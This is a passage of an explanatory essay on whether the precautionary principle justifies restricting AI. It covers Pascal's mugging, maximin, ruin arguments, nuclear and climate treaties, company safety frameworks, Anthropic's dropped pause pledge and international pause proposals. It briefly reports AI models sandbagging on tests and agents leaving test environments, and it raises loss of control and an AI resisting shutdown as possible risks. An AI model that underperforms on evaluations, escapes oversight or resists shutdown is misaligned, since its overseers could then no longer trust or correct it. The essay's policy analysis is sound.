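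His estimate that mathematicians could save over eight million lives by lowering the risk by 0.1 of a percentage point also depends on the risk they start from. They would have to remove one three-hundredth of a 30% risk but a quarter of a 0.4% risk, and a quarter is a lot to expect of one profession. Tsimerman thinks that something like an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term. Research can still be a sensible choice for a mathematician, since only governments can sign such a treaty.

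### If nothing can be ruled out

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a kind of harm, a level of knowledge about what would cause it, and a remedy. "We cannot rule it out" sets the required level of knowledge as low as possible. Manson called the version that combines this low requirement with a catastrophic harm the "catastrophe principle", and he thought it was fatally flawed.

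Turner and Hartzell explain his objection through Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the mere possibility of an eternal reward or punishment outweighs anything they could lose by believing. Critics replied that there might be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe just to be safe. If bare possibility is enough, this god must be considered too, and the wager no longer favours belief.

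A precaution might also lead to catastrophe. Nobody can rule out that stopping AI would leave humanity without the one system that could have designed a vaccine against a future plague. The catastrophe principle therefore forbids both building AI and not building it.

Manson's objection works only against arguments that rest on mere possibility, without evidence. Pascal's critics could answer his wager by inventing other gods because no god had better support than another. If there is more reason to think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe than that pausing its development could, the two possibilities no longer cancel out.

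A related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, concerns tiny probabilities multiplied by huge stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2007, and Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with many extra days of happy life. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will deliver. If the mugger promises a thousand quadrillion days, the expected gain is a thousand days, far more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal becomes more doubtful, the mugger can promise more days. Someone who always follows expected value can therefore be talked out of their money by anyone who promises a large enough reward.

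At 0.4%, the case for worrying about AI is not the Pascal's mugging that critics sometimes call it, because people routinely act on much smaller probabilities. In 2019 aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in about half a million flights, a chance of roughly 0.0004% per flight. The calculation above also limits the stakes to people now alive.

The charge is much fairer when the stakes include everyone who might ever live. Bostrom argued in 2013 that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save

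10^16 × 10^−8 = 100 million lives in expectation.

Nobody could measure such a small change in the risk, so anyone with a story about how their project might produce it could claim almost any budget, as the mugger does.

A precautionary principle that ignores very small risks is hard to apply consistently. With no exceptions, the principle would let any increase in catastrophic risk, however slight, outweigh any benefit. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that two kinds of exception each break a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet. Simple cases show why exceptions cause trouble. If people may ignore any increase below 0.001 of a percentage point, a thousand decisions that each follow the rule could together add almost a full percentage point. If they may ignore any total risk below 0.1%, a rise from 0.0999% to 0.1001% suddenly matters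 enormously, although the risk has barely changed. Regulators can tolerate such oddities, as they do with speed limits, but these cases show that no cut-off follows from the principle itself.

### Precaution has dangers of its own

Sunstein uses real cases to develop the charge that precaution forbids everything. He argues that the strong form gives no direction at all, rather than an overly cautious one, because regulation creates risks just as inaction does.

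Regulation can take away benefits. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs, but it also delays drugs that would have saved lives. Regulation can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and a town that cannot afford to remove arsenic from its water may close the waterworks, leaving people to dig wells whose water contains even more arsenic. And regulation costs money, which may shorten lives by making people poorer. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million to $15 million spent, though he does not endorse any one figure.

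Sunstein thinks people overlook these effects because of how they think about risk. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, so the harm a new technology might do seems worse than the good they would miss. They tend to trust nature and distrust inventions. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. All this could make people too worried about AI. But Sunstein also lists habits that work the other way, including unrealistic optimism and treating a danger as tiny because it is unpleasant to think about, so psychology alone can't show whether people worry too much or too little about AI.

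The most serious drawback of precaution about AI would be losing protection against other threats. The models that found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography gave governments time to replace it before an attacker found the same flaws. Better AI might also speed up vaccine development or help detect a new disease early.

Whether such protection could outweigh the danger of AI again depends on the forecaster. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the total existential risk over a century at about one in six, with AI contributing ten percentage points and all other dangers together less than seven. By those estimates, even an AI that eliminated every other existential risk would add more danger than it removed. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction from AI, so a perfectly protective AI would more than make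 up for its own danger. Real AI would protect people far from perfectly, and it also makes some of the other dangers worse, but a pause would only postpone the protection.

Defenders of the principle have a good reply to the charge of paralysis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that Sunstein attacks a version that any risk would trigger, and that he assumes the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions apply only to serious harm, and the two risks have often been very unequal. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos was dangerous, and many workers died of lung disease as a result, a far greater loss than an early switch to other materials would have caused. Regulators still need to compare risks, though, and Sunstein himself has proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes.

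### When does the worst case decide?

Several philosophers have tried to repair the precautionary principle by limiting when it applies. One approach starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People can use this rule without knowing any probabilities.

As a general rule, maximin is absurd. It would keep someone at home for ever because a car might hit them outside. Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted it to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

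- there are no reliable probabilities
- the decision-makers care little about what they might gain beyond the safe option
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes
- those outcomes are realistic

An article in Lawfare argued that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for a maximin strategy. AI arguably meets three of Gardiner's conditions, but it does not clearly meet the second, because many people care a great deal about what advanced AI might bring, including cures for diseases they already have. Gardiner thought climate change met this condition because the world could afford to cut emissions. A government could make the same case for a modest precaution on AI, such as a safety test that delayed a model by a month, but the case would be much harder to make for a ban lasting decades.

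### Plausibility, consistency and proportion

The philosopher David Resnik proposed taking "reasonable measures" against threats that are both serious and plausible. To count as plausible, a threat must have scientific arguments for it, but it need not be probable. People can judge those arguments by asking whether the threat fits with established knowledge, resembles anything that has happened before, and can be stated precisely. This test excludes the mugger and the vengeful god before anyone multiplies their probability by their stakes.

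Daniel Steel, another philosopher, focused on making the principle consistent. In his 2014 book on the subject, he began with the weak form, that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. He then required people to fill in Manson's three parts in proportion to each other. This means that the principle must not also advise against the precaution it recommends, and that people should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

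Steel first chooses a level of safety, then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. Suppose the aim is to avoid human extinction. If the standard is "we cannot rule it out", the principle recommends both stopping AI and not stopping it, so the standard is too low. Suppose the standard rises to "there is a known way for this to happen, and tests support some of the steps". Extinction by AI might meet that standard, since tests support the early steps, but extinction caused by a two-year pause almost certainly would not. The principle could then recommend a pause without contradicting itself, though the second requirement would rule the pause out if a less burdensome measure achieved the same safety.

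This answers Manson better than simply saying that AI is dangerous. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence people demand before applying the precautionary principle, the less useful it is in the uncertain cases it was meant for. If the last step were extinction, a standard that required tests of every step would be met too late to prevent it.

### Is ruin a special case?

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and four colleagues argued in 2014 that the precautionary principle should apply only to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and from which nobody can recover. They excluded harm that stays local, however terrible. They therefore applied the principle to genetically modified crops, which they thought could spread through ecosystems around the world, but not to nuclear power stations.

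Their central argument is about repetition. A gambler who can lose only part of his money can make it up later, so average winnings are a good guide to what he should do. Average winnings are a poor guide for a gambler who might lose everything, because he cannot play again. If each bet carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 bets is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%,

and the chance of surviving 5,000 is less than 1%. For AI, this means that a risk which seems acceptable for one new model may not be acceptable as a policy. If each generation of models carried a 0.1% chance of extinction, fifty generations would carry nearly 5%.

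Repeated risks do not have to end in ruin, though. If the first generation carried a 1% chance of ruin and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving all of them, however many there were, would be about 98%. It therefore matters whether people become safer with experience, not only how large the risk is today.

*What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, published on the website of Taleb's co-author Rupert Read, argues that greater uncertainty leaves more room for harm, so not knowing how bad a danger is strengthens the case for precaution. This is right when the possible losses far exceed the possible gains. When both are huge, as they may be with AI, uncertainty leaves more room for benefit as well as harm. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Uncertainty* argues more narrowly that people should invoke the precautionary principle when they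 cannot calculate the risk of ruin and have viable alternatives.

Modified crops show how easily people can class a risk as ruinous. Farmers have planted them on a large scale since 1996, and the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence in 2016 that food from them was riskier to health than other food. No ecosystem has collapsed because of them. This does not prove that the chance of ruin was zero in 2014, but by then scientists had nearly twenty years of harvests to study, and Taleb's group still relied mainly on the possibility that harm could spread. Distinguishing ruin from recoverable harm helps people decide how much a danger matters if it is real, but they still need a plausibility test to decide whether it might be real.

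### Future AI and a time machine

A far-fetched invention, the time machine, shows what the plausibility test does. Someone could use one to change the past and prevent everyone now alive from ever being born. The loss would be as large as human extinction. Nobody can strictly rule the machine out, because some solutions to Einstein's equations contain paths that lead back in time, and physicists have not proved that such paths are physically impossible.

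| Test | Future AI that escapes human control | Time machine that erases everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fit established knowledge? | Yes, no known law limits intelligence to the human level | Barely, since the best-known designs need forms of matter or energy that nobody knows how to make |
| Do any working parts exist? | Yes, models already break into networks and work for hours without help | No |
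| Has anything similar happened? | Agents have left test environments by accident, but none has stayed free | No |
| Can anyone state the steps? | The early ones, but the steps from escape to mass death remain vague | No |

The time machine fails, so we don't need to weigh its enormous stakes. Future AI passes, but its case is weakest on the last row, the one that Gary Marcus and the RAND team examined. People arguing for precaution on AI therefore don't need to rely on "we cannot rule it out". They have better reasons, which can become stronger or weaker as developers test new models.

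Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, was more doubtful in a post from early 2025. It questioned whether anyone knew enough about AI's dangers for the principle to apply, because experts disagreed so strongly about them. But disagreement is a poor reason to reject a plausibility test, since a threat can have good scientific arguments behind it while experts still dispute its probability. The weak form of the principle was written for such disputes. The post also came before the accidents and break-ins of 2026, which provided the kind of evidence Ethics Unwrapped had found missing, at least for the early steps.

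Passing the test does not settle how much to do. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence: weak evidence of harm might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify warning the public, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls. The main dangers of AI would then call for different responses. The evidence is best for cyberattacks, where models have already broken into real systems, and it is strong enough to support legal controls. For biological weapons, the public evidence that AI helps people make them is mixed, but the harm itself is well understood from natural pandemics, so it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

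The evidence on loss of control clearly supports research and disclosure. Whether it also supports restrictions depends on how large their drawbacks are and how likely they are to work, as the calculation with p showed. A system that kept itself running after its developers had seriously tried to shut it down could provide stronger evidence. Developers would probably see this first, so even people who reject the rest of the strong form have a good reason to support requiring developers to share what they find.

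## What would the same precaution look like for AI?

Governments have spent decades on precautions against nuclear war and climate change, and people who want rules for AI often suggest copying them. The nuclear and climate rules began with very different amounts of evidence. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities before there were rules to control them, whereas governments agreed the first climate treaty before scientists could be sure that people were warming the planet.

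### Inspections and test bans

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control every dangerous nuclear facility, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was building a bomb, would not accept the plan unless the Americans disarmed first. Both governments knew what the weapon could do, so better evidence of the danger would not have led them to agree.

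The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found it easier to agree about a smaller harm that people could measure. Scientists had detected strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests, in milk and in children's teeth. In 1963 the three countries banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* explains that countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five promise to pursue disarmament in return. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 members.

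The treaty has done more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than to get rid of them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally's. It also has gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991.

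In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions, while Iran wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. Kimball (2026) concludes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that countries still voice strong support for the treaty but have done too little to carry it out.

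A treaty can influence behaviour even if it never takes effect. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests is not in force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. Yet a worldwide network of sensors already monitors for nuclear explosions, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested a weapon since 1998, though the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020.

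### The IPCC and the Paris Agreement

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988. In its first report, in 1990, the panel was certain that emissions would cause extra warming, but thought that natural variation might explain much of the warming so far. It did not expect clear proof for at least a decade. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992 anyway. The convention is a better precedent for AI than the NPT, although climate scientists had the advantage that physicists had understood the greenhouse effect since the nineteenth century.

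The convention set no binding limits on emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country must submit a new target every five years, but it chooses the target itself and faces no penalty for missing it.

Since countries adopted the agreement, the warming projected by 2100 under existing policies has fallen from 3–3.5°C to 2.8°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives the agreement much of the credit, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Solar and wind power also grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, partly because of climate policies and partly because they became so cheap, so nobody can say exactly how much the agreement achieved.

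Progress has since slowed. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C and finds that climate action has essentially stalled for five years. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimates that the American withdrawal from the agreement in January 2026 cancels about 0.1°C of the earlier improvement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in October 2026 UNEP called a temporary breach of the 1.5°C limit inevitable. According to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. The new national targets would cut them by 11 to 15%, a quarter to a third of what is needed.

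Governments acted early on climate change, but chose rules too weak for the problem. Early rules for AI could also be too weak.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads. Half a century later, people knew about smog and traffic deaths, but by then they had built their cities around driving.

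Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to prefer choices they could reverse and to look actively for signs that they had chosen badly. For AI, that favours keeping a model on the developer's own servers, where the company can restrict or withdraw it, over publishing its weights (the numbers needed to run it), which nobody can then recall. But publishing the weights lets independent researchers study the model and frees other countries from depending on a foreign company.

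The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities could leave them unprepared or make prevention impossible. Collingridge was mainly concerned with technologies becoming harder to change, whereas the evidence dilemma is about research falling behind AI.

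Anthropic ran into that problem with biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high (Anthropic, 2026). The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

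Even with this dilemma, not every early measure is a gamble. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. Its approach is to prepare now for some dangers and postpone work on others until it knows more about the abilities they would require. Postponing is sensible only if the warning comes early enough to finish that work in time.

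### A scientific panel for AI

Research and monitoring are the least controversial response, because they are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. The United Nations created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel published a preliminary report in July, and its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

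Like the IPCC, the panel assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. It will report every year, while the IPCC takes five to seven years over each full assessment. The panel's main disadvantage is that companies hold most of the evidence about the strongest AI models, whereas anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that companies largely design their own safety tests.

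The panel called the evidence dilemma serious but "not insurmountable". Its agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* is not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, so it cannot examine AI in nuclear command, where AI could most directly add to the risk of nuclear war.

Better monitoring could also come from incident reports, tests by independent laboratories and records of how people use models after release. Monitoring doesn't stop a dangerous model by itself, so governments and companies would still have to decide what to do about a worrying result.

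### Rules that wait for a dangerous ability

An if-then commitment is one way to decide in advance. A developer promises to apply stronger safeguards or stop if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of them built on such promises.

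These rules seem to offer a compromise between people who fear future AI and people who think the fears are exaggerated, because both can support them without agreeing about the future. Suppose testing costs a developer $20 million a year, and the safeguards would cost another $1 billion if a model crossed the threshold. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of that happening within a year expects the rule to cost $40 million. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects it to cost $620 million, but also expects it to prevent serious harm.

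The compromise works best before any model reaches the threshold. Once one does, a sceptic can still say that success in a test is a poor guide to real-world harm, and that the threshold was too low. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for instance, accept that AI's abilities will keep improving but oppose restrictions on developing it. To agree on more than testing, the two sides would have to settle beforehand which test result counts and what action it requires.

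AI companies disagree about how to respond to a dangerous model. In the frameworks that the 2026 report compares, Meta would stop developing a model with a "critical" risk, while Microsoft would review it further and add safeguards. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations state what probability of disaster would be unacceptable, but the companies' frameworks rarely do.

### From company promises to law

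GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* names the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that build on these frameworks.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developers with the main duties | Those whose models took more than 10^25 calculations to train | Over 10^26 calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the largest models |
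| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million in Europe but only $1 million for a first violation in New York, which is too little to change a major business decision. Europe's AI Act also gives regulators more power. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

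All three laws use computing power to decide which models to cover, because officials can count calculations more easily than they can measure danger. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Developers can now make a model more capable by letting it calculate for longer when it answers, which doesn't add to the computing used in training. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If they halved the amount every year, a model that needs 32 times the legal limit today could be trained within the limit after five years.

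The two American laws mostly require companies to publish their own safety rules and follow them. This makes it easier to punish a company that breaks its rules, but the laws largely let developers choose the capability thresholds.

### Missed thresholds and moved thresholds

A rule based on tests fails if the tests miss a dangerous ability. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and in experiments some have deliberately scored below their real ability, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Testers may also lack the time or skill to get the best performance out of a model.

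Infrequent testing adds to the problem. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment at least every three months. The company then changed this to six, because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve the tests. If dangerous abilities doubled as quickly as METR's time horizons do, every 3.6 months, they would grow between assessments by a factor of

2^(3 / 3.6) ≈ 1.8 in three months, or 2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2 in six.

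A developer that tested every six months would therefore have to act when a model was less than a third of the way to the dangerous level. Anthropic once used a safety margin like this, measured in computing power, but dropped the fixed number because it thought the science was too immature to justify one.

Companies can also move a threshold as they approach it. The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows the company both loosening and tightening its rules. In 2024 it decided that an AI able to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic explained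 that so few employees could do this that the change barely affected the risk. That may be correct, but a company that writes, interprets and revises its own rules can usually find a reason to change them.

An outside regulator could solve part of this problem by approving changes before they take effect. It would still need some freedom to revise the thresholds, since a rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would have missed much of what AI agents can do now.

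### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 went further than most company promises. It "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026.

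Its reasons were that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company alone might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards. Its main argument was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Suppose a careful and a careless developer are equally likely to build the first system that could cause a catastrophe. The chance that it does so is 2% if the careful one builds it and 6% if the careless one does. The total risk is then

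(0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 6%) = 4%.

If the careful developer stops alone, the risk rises to 6%. If both developers stop until they have better safeguards, it might fall to 1%. The numbers are invented, but they show how it can be dangerous for one company to pause alone even when a joint pause would be valuable.

The argument depends on the careless developer carrying on regardless. If the careful developer's pause eased the pressure to hurry, and the careless one used the time to bring its own risk below 4%, the pause would make the world safer. Every company could also believe that it is the careful one, and then none would ever pause.

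Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures of their own. Neither is likely in a close race with a careless rival, which is when people would most want somebody to slow down. The company has also replaced some firm commitments with public goals and regular risk reports, one of which METR later reviewed. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

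Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered this a broken promise, and that some concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic's policy did lead it to build better filters against biological misuse, and both Anthropic and OpenAI later said they had slowed some training for safety reasons. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome gives the public little protection in the cases that matter most.

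### Could countries agree to a pause?

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested no company can slow down alone without regulation. If they are right, a real pause would need government action. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no major developer stopped and no government forced one to.

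Some later proposals copy arms control more closely. Researchers at MIRI, an AI safety institute, have drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and monitors large collections of AI chips.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. They are hard to make, and at several steps in their production a single company has at least 80% of the world market. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, so an agreement between the two governments could cover 90% of that power. But inspectors would have a harder job than they do with uranium. The same chips run hospital software and train dangerous models, a thief can copy a finished model in hours, and any fixed limit on computing power would become less effective as AI needed less of it.

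The politics are also difficult. The United States voted against even a scientific panel, and the 1946 plan failed although nobody doubted the danger. A pause lasting years would delay medical benefits and might give an advantage to any country that cheated. Supporters can answer that agreement would be easier after a disaster but could be useless by then, especially if the disaster were a permanent loss of control.

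Governments could copy what worked for nuclear tests and build ways to detect violations before agreeing on a ban. Registering large groups of chips and testing ways to verify how they are used would cost far less than stopping AI development. Governments could then pause development without waiting years for inspectors if the danger arrived, and would lose little if it never did.

### Restriction or resilience?

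Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend most of this effort on resilience. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, hospitals can keep offline copies of their records, and governments can store vaccines and protective equipment. These measures help no matter who built the AI. They also protect against attackers who use models with published weights, which no developer can monitor, or who use no AI at all.

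There is also little research on how well resilience measures work against dangers from AI, according to the 2026 report, and many are still at an early stage. Money is another obstacle, because the benefits are spread across society and no single company has much reason to pay for the measures. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting social systems total up to £4 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

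Resilience helps most against harms that people can survive and repair, such as cyberattacks and many epidemics. It helps much less against an AI system that has permanently taken control, since recovery would by definition be impossible. Even against cyberattacks, it works only if defenders have time to prepare.
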